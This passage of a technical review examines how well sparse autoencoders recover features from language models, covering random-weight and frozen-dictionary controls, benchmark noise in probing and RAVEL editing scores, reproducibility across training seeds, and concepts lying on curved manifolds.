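Karvonen and colleagues chose the facts themselves, and they note that many of the latents reflect uninteresting surface properties, such as the presence of certain tokens. Othello models may also differ from language models in how many features they use at once. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that in some layers of one Othello model, the number of active latents approached 128, the activation's number of dimensions, compared with a typical 10 to 20 in a language-model layer with 512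 dimensions.

### Words and their roles in a sentence

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (August 2026), Zhang and McCoy studied full-sized language models using text restricted so that its properties were known. Every sentence had the form "the actor will see the chef", with words drawn from 77 occupations and five verbs. Each sentence contains three of 159 possible role-and-word pairs, such as "actor as subject". They tested three language models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search.

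For the language models, Zhang and McCoy trained the SAEs on activations at the final full stop. Since the current token is always the same, any difference in the activations has to come from earlier words. They assigned each latent the pair it fitted best on the training sentences. On new sentences, they measured how often the latent was stronger in a sentence with that pair than in one without it (guessing would give 50%).

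Ordinary TopK SAEs scored between 94% and 98% on the language models and between 73% and 93% on the embedding models. SAEs that also learned from the correct labels scored at least 97% on all six models. Zhang and McCoy built other SAEs from a formula that combines a vector for each word with a vector for its role, and these scored at least 95%. The activations therefore contain these word-role pairs in a form that an SAE can represent, even where ordinary training finds them less reliably.

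The scores are less informative about roles than they look. A latent that fires on "actor" whether the actor is the subject or the object would still score over 99% for "actor as subject", because only one in 77 of the sentences in which the actor is not the subject has the actor as its object. The score also averages over latents, so it cannot be used to count how many of the 159 pairs have a latent. Comparing "the actor will see the chef" with "the chef will see the actor" would better test whether a latent represents the role as well as the word.

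## Random controls: untrained models and frozen dictionaries

Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish trained board-game models from random ones because the SAEs for random models captured very little about the board. But they knew in advance which facts to look for. For ordinary text, researchers mostly rely on general scores such as auto-interpretability. Two groups have checked whether these scores also distinguish trained weights from random ones, one by randomizing weights in the language model and the other by randomizing weights in the SAE.

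### Five versions of Pythia

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of the model at each size.

| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Random, word vectors kept | Random numbers replace all weights except the learned vectors for words at the model's input and output |
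| Fully random | Random numbers replace all weights, including the word vectors |
| Step 0 | The model has the weights it had before training began |
| Noise control | The weights are the trained ones, but each token gets a new random vector every time it appears |

In the second and third versions, the random numbers have the same mean and variance as the weights they replace. The noise control checks the scoring. If a token such as "the" has a different vector each time it occurs, no latent can respond to it consistently, and labels should predict firings no better than chance.

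Heap and colleagues drew 100 random latents from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B write a label for each latent, and tested the labels by fuzzing. The scores for the three random versions were close to those for the trained model and far from those for the noise control. Detection, which is better at exposing labels that name the right word but miss the context, also gave similar scores for trained and random models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high detection scores for an SAE trained on a random GPT-2.

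Explained variance was also broadly similar. Another common measure, how well the language model predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction, cannot be used here because a random model predicts badly even with its own activations. Neither training the SAEs on ten times as much text nor using larger or smaller dictionaries changed the pattern.

The scores were also not very sensitive to the quality of the SAE. For Pythia-1B, the researchers trained deliberately weak SAEs with only twice as many latents as the activation has dimensions and four latents active at a time. These SAEs explained clearly less variance but had similar auto-interpretability scores. Scores dropped only in an extreme case, when an SAE trained on just a million tokens scored much worse in the deeper layers.

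### What the scores miss

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random models' latents were simpler. To test this, they took the text on which each latent fires most strongly and measured how its activation was spread over different tokens. If p is a token's share of the latent's total activation, the token entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3.

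Token entropy rose with depth in the trained model, but in the random models it was generally lower and did not rise. So latents in the trained model's deeper layers respond to a wider range of tokens, while the deeper layers of the random models still have latents for single words.

The examples in the paper make the difference easier to see. Heap and colleagues list nine randomly chosen latents from the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, and in the examples they show, each fires on a single token. Three of them are:

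| Version | Token | Where it fires | Label, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | "trainers" | Tennis coaches, medical simulators, running shoes | People who train others, units of measurement, abbreviations |
| Word vectors kept | "small" | Small dogs, a small version of a product | Adjectives describing size |
| Fully random | "Stark" | Starkville, "Stark Raving", Tony Stark | People or entities with authority over something |

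The latent for "trainers" fires whether the word means coaches or shoes, so it follows the word rather than a meaning. A latent like this can still get an abstract label. For example, the label "adjectives describing size" fits every place where the latent for "small" fires, but nothing in the examples suggests that it would also fire on "tiny" or "huge".

The three latents listed for the trained model are not much more impressive. One fires on "Security", one mostly on "Development" in phrases like "Economic Development", and one on a mixture of code and symbols that its label does not explain. Three latents are too few to judge a dictionary, but they show that a trained model also has word latents, as Dooms and Wilhelm found in GPT-2.

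Comparing entropy and score for individual latents is more informative than averaging over 100 latents, which hides any that have both high entropy and high scores. In the random models, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower scores, so the labels worked worse as the latents fired on more kinds of tokens. In the trained model this relationship was weaker, and some latents did have both high entropy and high scores. These latents fire on many different tokens, but a short description still predicts where they fire, as it should for an abstract latent.

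Token entropy does not measure abstraction, though. The noise control had consistently high entropy because its latents fire on nothing in particular. A latent for punctuation marks would also have fairly high entropy, even though it depends only on the current token. Entropy would be zero for a latent that fires on "the" in mathematical text, despite its dependence on the subject. Heap and colleagues present the measure as a preliminary proof of concept.

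### Why random layers preserve words

The likely explanation starts from superposition. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few vectors from a large stock, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The columns of WD replace the columns of D, but the same few entries of z are still active. An SAE could therefore find those entries about as easily after the random layer as before it. If the word vectors entering the model already have this sparse structure, random layers will mostly preserve it.

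Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested a small random network on artificial data. They compared inputs built from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions with random noise of the same mean and variance. SAEs needed much less activity to describe the sparse inputs than to describe the noise. After both had passed through the network, this difference almost disappeared, mainly because the noise had become easier to describe sparsely. Random networks may therefore create some apparent sparsity of their own.

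The researchers then tried GloVe, a set of learned word vectors that predates today's language models. These were also easier to describe sparsely than noise, but by a smaller margin than the artificial data. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of the result comes from sparsity in the input and how much from the random layers.

The comparison between versions suggests that an SAE needs only a consistent vector for each token to learn a latent for a common word. Two of the random versions have random word vectors, so learned similarities between words can't explain their scores. Like the trained model, and unlike the noise control, these versions give each token the same vector every time it appears. Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing what is there, so the token's vector is still part of the sum in deeper layers.

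### How researchers read the result

In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, participants compared the finding to a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon seemed to show brain activity. Several thought the problem lay in how researchers evaluate SAEs. One pointed out that word latents are the easiest to label, since the label only has to name the word, so an SAE with only word latents can get a high average score.

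The same participant recalled that Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model had already included a version with random weights. The SAE for that version had many latents for single tokens such as "span" and "file". Its other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as code, and the team could not find sensible interpretations for them. This supports the view that SAEs for trained and random models differ in ways that people can see, although the evidence comes from a very small model and the team's own inspection. One participant did not defend SAEs and was unsurprised that they learn features of the data rather than of the model.

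Heap and colleagues have since narrowed their conclusion. In the first version of their paper, from January 2025, they suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the revised version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which appeared at ICLR in 2026, they fault the metrics. They now claim only that a high average score does not prove that SAEs capture anything extra from trained models, not that SAEs fail to do so.

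This seems right. The random models are strong evidence that a latent can be readable without reflecting anything the model learned, but they are not evidence that latents never reflect what a model learned.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE instead. The activations still contain everything the language model has learned, so a readable latent may well reflect the model even if the SAE is partly random. The experiment can show how much the usual scores depend on the SAE having learned its own vectors.

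They trained three restricted designs alongside ordinary SAEs:

- In the **frozen decoder**, the decoder vectors are random and never change. The encoder trains normally, so each latent can still learn when to fire.
- In the **frozen encoder**, the encoder vectors are random and never change. A latent fires when the activation points far enough in its random direction, and training sets only its threshold and its decoder vector.
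- In the **soft-frozen decoder**, the decoder vectors start at random and may move a limited distance. If a vector's cosine similarity with its starting direction falls below 0.8, training pushes it back.

The experiments used two layers of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents per SAE, and one layer of Llama-3-8B, with 131,072. To measure auto-interpretability, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini label 200 random latents from each SAE and tested each label on 100 snippets, half of which made the latent fire. Labels for the soft-frozen SAE scored about 0.87 on average and those for the fully trained SAE scored 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

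Some latents in Korznikov and colleagues' restricted SAEs have labels that sound abstract, such as words expressing kindness, or expressions about future events and deadlines. The researchers chose these from the highest-scoring latents, so they have the same weakness as the showpieces from Claude 3 Sonnet. Still, the examples make it harder to argue from a few impressive latents that an SAE has found the right directions.

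### Changing Paris without changing French

The third score in the comparison, after auto-interpretability and sparse probing, comes from RAVEL, a test of whether one can edit a single fact about something and leave the others alone. It works as follows:

1. The language model reads a sentence about Paris, and the SAE encodes the activation at "Paris" into latents.
2. The SAE does the same for another city, such as Tokyo.
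3. A training procedure selects a set of latents whose values should move from Tokyo to Paris, in order to change the country.
4. The SAE decodes the mixture, and the language model continues from the edited activation.

A good edit changes the model's output for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its output for the language spoken there as French. The "cause" score measures how often the intended fact changes, and the "isolation" score measures how often the other facts stay the same. The final score is the average of the two.

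An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 on this average, because it gets about 0 for cause and 1 for isolation. An edit that turns Paris into Tokyo completely also scores about 0.5, with 1 for cause and 0 for isolation. Only the part of a score above 0.5 is therefore evidence of a selective edit.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It includes two stricter versions of the soft-frozen decoder and two versions of the frozen decoder.

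| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
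| Frozen decoder, directions matched to activations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that restricted SAEs score 0.69 in probing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE, and 0.73 in causal editing, against 0.72. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which does poorly on RAVEL, the causal editing benchmark. The soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 there but does worse in probing. No single restricted SAE in the table matches the trained one on every measure.

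The strict controls are clearly worse than the fully trained SAEs in two of the three columns. With JumpReLU, the best frozen decoder explains 0.58 of the variance, against 0.85 for the fully trained SAE. On RAVEL, the trained BatchTopK SAE scores 0.22 above the floor, the frozen encoder 0.14, and the frozen decoders only 0.05 to 0.06.

The better frozen decoder still contains some information about the language model. Its directions are random, but the researchers drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they tend to lie along the directions in which activations vary most. Uniformly random directions explain only 0.43 of the variance.

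Results from the other two layers add little about causal editing. On layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, even the fully trained SAEs score between 0.51 and 0.53 on RAVEL. The restricted SAEs score close to this only because hardly any of the SAEs can make a selective edit at those layers.

### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE in reconstruction, auto-interpretability and causal editing, so much depends on whether it is really a random baseline. A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to the starting direction. But a vector of length one that has a component of 0.8 along its starting direction can have a component of

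√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

at right angles to it. Training is free to choose where that component points.

A cosine of 0.6 is large in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. If the model has a feature at right angles to a decoder vector's starting direction, training can raise the cosine between the vector and the feature from 0 to 0.6, almost 30 times the typical chance value. The vector would still match the feature poorly, but much better than a random direction would.

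Korznikov and colleagues defend the design by calculating that the probability that a given feature has a cosine of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. The soft-frozen SAE therefore almost certainly has no vector pointing exactly at that feature. However, the same formula gives a probability below 10⁻¹⁷⁵ for a cosine of at least 0.6, so even partial alignment is very unlikely without training in such a high-dimensional space.

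Their other argument is that the downstream scores barely fall when the limit is tightened. At a cosine of 0.95, the SAE still gets 0.68 on RAVEL. This suggests that RAVEL doesn't require well-aligned decoder vectors, but a cosine of 0.95 still leaves a learned component of 0.31, about 15 times the typical chance value. Removing that component lowers the RAVEL score by 0.12, three times the drop between the fully trained SAE and the 0.95 limit. Explained variance also falls more in this final step, from 0.69 to 0.43, so the small learned component seems to account for much of the SAE's performance.

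Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen design because they had seen something similar in ordinary training. One JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of the training steps, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its decoder vectors had moved little by then. They suspect that SAEs get much of their performance from small adjustments to random directions. This is compatible with real learning, since a small change of direction can contain a lot of information about the model.

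Auto-interpretability and probing scores are also harder to interpret because they depend on when latents fire. Both decoder-based controls train the encoder without restriction, so a latent with a random decoder vector can still learn to fire on a consistent kind of text. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder may be learning to select useful combinations from a large random dictionary, but they do not claim to have confirmed this.

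Only the frozen encoder randomises the direction that determines when a latent fires, and about 30% of its latents still have an auto-interpretability score above 0.7. The trained SAE scores much higher, with an average of 0.90. Random directions may score this well because similar texts have similar activations in a trained language model, so the texts furthest along a random direction may share a topic or word that a label can describe.

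### Ties, noise and blunt tests

The claim that restricted SAEs "match" trained ones is also too strong statistically. Korznikov and colleagues compared restricted and fully trained SAEs over three training runs each. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three runs, the tests may have missed real differences in the other comparisons.

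The probing gap is much larger on layer 19 of Gemma than on layer 12. On layer 19, the trained JumpReLU SAE scores 0.81 and the best restricted one scores 0.74. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the high scores of restricted SAEs to dictionary size, because among tens of thousands of latents, a few will track almost any concept by chance, and the method picks the best one.

Chanin measured how much scores on these benchmarks vary across repeated runs on the same SAE. On a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, single-latent probing scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, so a single comparison can't show either that the trained SAE is better or that the two are equal. A newer version of the probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, can detect differences of 0.004 and would be a better way to repeat the comparison.

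Chanin's smallest reliable difference for auto-interpretability was 0.016, so the trained SAE's lead of about 0.03 over the soft-frozen one is probably more than scoring noise. That threshold does not cover differences between training runs, however.

Chanin's artificial data suggest that probing scores contain some information about dictionary quality. Scores from single latents rose with the dictionary's similarity to the true features, with rank correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the test becomes too easy when the probe can use more latents. With 16, almost every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. So a high probing score can rule out a very poor dictionary, but it doesn't show that the dictionary is good.

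One could defend SAEs by saying that groups of latents, rather than single ones, represent concepts. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and steer latents one at a time, so this defence would give up the method's main use. They also report that restricted SAEs stay within 3% to 8% of trained ones when probing uses five latents. But on layer 12, the trained BatchTopK SAE's lead grows from 0.03 with one latent to 0.05 with five, which is slight evidence that its latents work better together.

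### What an average score can certify

Korznikov and colleagues, like Heap and colleagues, direct their conclusion at the metrics, calling their findings a critique of current evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The evidence supports this critique more clearly than it supports any claim about the latents themselves. A high average auto-interpretability score shows that many latents have triggers a language model can describe, but not that these triggers are abstract, that the model under study learned them, or that the decoder vectors point in the directions that model uses.

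The random controls therefore mostly test whether latents reflect something learned. A score supports that claim only if it is higher for the trained model than for a random copy, and the difference matters more than the score itself. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted designs alongside any new SAE and comparing them on each metric separately. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* applies a similar rule to reproducibility by comparing every similarity score with the score for random dictionaries. With limited training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoder vectors from different runs was still within 1.5% of the level expected by chance.

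In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that researchers have kept adding metrics without agreeing on what an SAE is for. They propose that its latents should be "atomic interpretable units", basic pieces that can be used to explain the model. From this they derive five requirements: each latent represents one concept, no two latents represent the same concept, the dictionary covers all the concepts, no latent is dead, and only a few are active at a time.

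Zhang and Wang also replace the yes-or-no question in the usual scoring with a ranking task. They show a language model three snippets on which a latent fires weakly, moderately and strongly, and ask it to rank them using only the label. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. They checked the test on 80 artificial latents by pairing each correct label with one that swapped the strong and moderate cases. The ranking test scored the correct label higher for all 80, while yes-or-no methods such as fuzzing did so for at most 22. A label can therefore pass the standard tests while being wrong about what the latent responds to most.

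They then ranked latents by "dominance", a latent's average share of the total activation on a token. Across more than 600 SAEs, the ordering was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, and it did not appear for JumpReLU SAEs. Dominant latents also had about 1.6 times the usual number of near-duplicates, which are other latents pointing in almost the same direction.

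Some of these near-duplicates fire in different places. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Adding either decoder vector to the activations still changed the model's output in almost the same way. Labeling one latent "articles" and the other "possessives" would be accurate, but it would not show that they have a similar effect.

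Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation, but dominance measures only how strongly they fire. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the latents that fired most strongly were often not the ones that affected the answer most. Requiring one latent per concept also assumes a list of concepts at some level of detail. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that researchers have to choose that level, and the experiments on dictionary size give little reason to think that training an SAE will remove the need to choose.

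## Whether a second training run finds the same latents

Every SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on an arbitrary number called the seed. If SAEs uncover features that the language model already has, changing the seed should make little difference. But Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only 30% of their latents. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents, and both had the same design and training text.

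### Matching two dictionaries

Latents come in no particular order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it was paired with the same latent both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

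Two latents can count as shared with a cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, so they need not be identical. But the threshold is far above chance. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the model studied most closely, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, and found that they shared 42% of their latents. They then trained seven more. On average, about 35% of the latents in one run had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would never recur, however many runs were added.

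Latents found in more runs had higher auto-interpretability scores on average, but many unshared ones were also easy to label. One unshared latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Its partner in the other run fired on characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose selected this pair for the contrast, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a latent can be easy to label even if a second run doesn't find it.

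Feature absorption does not seem to be the main cause. Paulo and Belrose note that absorption becomes more common with longer training and with fewer active latents, but the overlap between runs increased in both cases. They think the cause is that the loss has many local optima (solutions that no small change to the weights can improve), and different seeds lead to different ones. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap. In the 2026 version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose add that TopK may make the problem worse because it switches latents on and off abruptly.

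According to Google DeepMind, every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so similarities between those SAEs may come partly from their common starting weights.

### Latents that nearly always return

Nine runs are too few to estimate how often a particular latent reappears. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them. This is much higher than 42%, perhaps partly because the dictionaries are smaller and the encoder vectors don't have to match.

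The average combines many latents that reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group that reappeared in almost none, and relatively few in between. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

| SAE for layer 7 of GPT-2 | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
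| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

ReLU SAEs are the most reproducible, but they reconstruct activations less well at a similar L0. A ReLU SAE with 91 active latents explains about as much variance as a TopK SAE with 32 and still has far fewer unstable latents.

For TopK, reproducibility falls as k rises. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper drop in Pythia-70M, from 64% stable latents at k = 64 to 3% at k = 256, where most latents hardly ever fired. *Sparse but Wrong* found that a low L0 forces latents to mix features, so k should not simply be set as low as possible. Runs with different seeds can also learn the same mistake. Absorption lowers the loss, for instance, so training pushes every run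 toward a latent for words that start with S that doesn't fire on "short".

Reproducibility seems to reflect something the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the latents changed from run to run. Auto-interpretability scores, by contrast, had largely failed to distinguish trained models from random ones. This instability is a little surprising, because a random model also gives each word a consistent vector, which one might expect every SAE to find.

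### What the unstable latents respond to

Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Among latents whose labels had a detection score above 0.7, "substring" appears in 38.9% of labels for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones. "Phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. Typical unstable latents respond to words that begin with "Tor" or contain "cran", while typical stable ones respond to expressions of purpose such as "so as to", or to words about peace and calm. From the label alone, GPT-5 correctly classified a latent as stable or unstable in 88 of 100 cases.

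Most latents with "substring" in their labels are stable, even though a larger share of unstable latents have such labels. The comparison includes 6,547 stable latents and only 1,020 unstable ones, so the word appears in the labels of about 740 stable latents and about 400 unstable ones. Some other latents that return in every run are also local, responding to a single word or a few close synonyms.

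To find out how much stable and unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set random samples of each to zero in separate tests. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents fire less often and less strongly. They then measured how much variance the remaining latents explained and how well GPT-2 predicted text when it ran on the resulting reconstruction. Removing unstable latents worsened both measures much less than removing stable ones.

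The rarity of unstable latents doesn't explain this result. A group of unstable latents four times as large as the stable group fires about 1.6 times as often in total (4 × 0.18 ÷ 0.44), so each firing must matter less on average. Losing the unstable latents matters little if a researcher mainly wants to know which latents contribute most to the reconstruction. But the test measures average effects on text, so a few unstable latents could still matter a lot for particular words.

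### The same plane divided differently

An unstable latent need not be a response to nothing. Suppose a language model represents the tone of a text with two numbers, the first for how pleasant it is and the second for how agitated. Two runs of an SAE could divide this plane as follows:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | pleased (1, 0); alarmed (−0.5, 0.87); gloomy (−0.5, −0.87) | excited (0.5, 0.87); unhappy (−1, 0); relaxed (0.5, −0.87) |
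| A pleased text, (1, 0) | "pleased" at 1 | "excited" at 1 and "relaxed" at 1 |
| An excited text, (0.5, 0.87) | "pleased" at 1 and "alarmed" at 1 | "excited" at 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both texts perfectly. Each needs one latent for one text and two for the other, so if tones are spread evenly around the plane, both have the same average loss. The closest pair of latents across the two runs has a cosine of only 0.5, so none of the six latents counts as shared. All six labels are still accurate, and both runs found the same plane.

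Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a synthetic test with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in random directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, while the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane itself recurred much more reliably than expected by chance.

In GPT-2, unstable latents use the equivalent of an estimated 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable latents. The dimensions that best describe the unstable latents of one run also describe those of other runs well. A classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors worked about as well on another run.

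However, 450 dimensions is more than half of the whole space, so the runs would overlap substantially even by chance. The classifier is better evidence that unstable latents lie in the same region across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that an arbitrary choice of axes may not explain every unstable latent.

Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours in the dictionary were more stable, which does not fit this account so neatly. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region should leave more freedom in how to divide it. Crowding was the best single predictor of whether a latent would recur. Given one stable and one unstable latent, it ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time.

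Latents in crowded regions might match only because something similar is always nearby. To check, Lim and colleagues compared when the matched latents fired. Their activations had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of the second-best matches had almost none, so the matches were mostly real. Both papers could be right, because having many close neighbours is different from lying in a smaller subspace. But it can't be true that the axes are free to rotate wherever latents are dense.

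Some of the instability seems to be an arbitrary choice of axes within real structure, so "noise" is a poor description of unstable latents as a group. The instability still weakens claims about single latents. In the example, the claim that the model has a feature for alarm would apply only to run 1, while the claim that it represents tone in two dimensions would hold for both runs.

### Concepts on curved surfaces

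Some concepts may lie along a curve, which could give training runs more ways to differ in the latents they learn. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped the latents of a GPT-2 SAE by their decoder vectors. In some groups, the reconstructed activations for days, months or years lay in order around a circle.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B represents days, colours, temperatures and other concepts as manifolds, which are curves, surfaces or their equivalents in more dimensions. They describe two tidy ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. In "capture", a few latents span the space that contains the whole curve, and the same ones fire everywhere along it. In "tiling", each latent covers one stretch of the curve.

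The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained needed many more latents to reconstruct a curve than the curve has dimensions, and the latents overlapped, a pattern they call dilution. When the curve represented calendar years, some latents fired on years with a particular final digit, while others carried information about the decade. A label such as "years ending in 7" could be correct but would describe only part of how the model represents time.

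Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains some of the instability between seeds, since two runs can divide the same curve at different points and both be valid. They recommend studying groups of latents, which they find by identifying latents that fire together more or less often than their individual frequencies would predict. This method recovered the known groups for temperature and colour and also revealed one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Similarity between decoder vectors was a poor guide to which latents belonged together.

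Some of these arrangements may not be continuous. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) concludes that the weekdays are better described as seven separate directions, because there is little evidence that the arcs between them encode meaningful intermediate states. If so, a dictionary with one latent per day would be the natural description, and the axes would not be arbitrary.

Bhalla and colleagues show that moving an activation gradually from Wednesday to Thursday changes the model's output smoothly. But the output could also change smoothly if Wednesday and Thursday were two separate points and ordinary text never produced the activations between them. The argument from curved surfaces is more convincing for concepts such as temperature, whose intermediate values clearly mean something.

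### Getting different runs to agree

More training data helps a second run find the same latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They kept the number of training steps fixed and used Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared latent.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK latents shared with the reference | ReLU latents shared with the reference |
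|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

All these SAEs were trained on Gemma 2 2B. With 25 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the reference, so reconstruction quality is weak evidence of whether an SAE has converged on particular latents. Even at 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, but most latents pointed in a rather different direction from their partners.

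This experiment varies the amount of data but may not vary the seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same weights. If they did, SAEs trained from different starting weights could overlap even less.

More data alone does not seem to eliminate unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%. Pooling latents from several runs worked better. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It had far fewer unstable latents and explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Its auto-interpretability score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, though it did slightly worse on two tests of targeted interventions.

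Changing the encoder also made dictionaries from different seeds more alike in *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which tested several language and vision models. An ordinary SAE chooses its active latents with a single matrix multiplication, whereas the paper's method searches for a good sparse combination separately for each activation. Some of the disagreement between ordinary SAEs therefore comes from their encoder, and the activations may determine the dictionary more closely than that disagreement suggests.

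### Is there one right dictionary?

Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same latents under certain conditions. One condition is that the best dictionary is unique, which the curved surfaces and arbitrary axes give reason to doubt.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic. With TopK SAEs for a language model, they reached an average cosine of 0.80 between matched decoder vectors from different runs, which doesn't mean that 80% of latents were shared. They also adapted a theorem showing that two runs must find the same dictionary if every activation is a sum of at most k latents, the reconstruction is perfect, different combinations of k latents never give the same activation, and the data is varied enough.

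The theorem guarantees that k × C(n, k)² activations are enough, where n is the number of latents, k is the number active at once, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n latents. For a toy test with 16 features, three of them active, this is 940,800 activations. Song and colleagues used only 50,000, and TopK SAEs still recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.97. For the GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 64, the formula gives a number with more than 360 digits. The theorem shows that a unique dictionary is possible, but it doesn't guarantee that a real SAE has found one.

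In the same toy test, the ReLU SAE reached only 0.63, whereas in GPT-2 ReLU was the more reproducible design. The results may differ because the toy TopK SAEs used the true value of k, which nobody knows for a language model.

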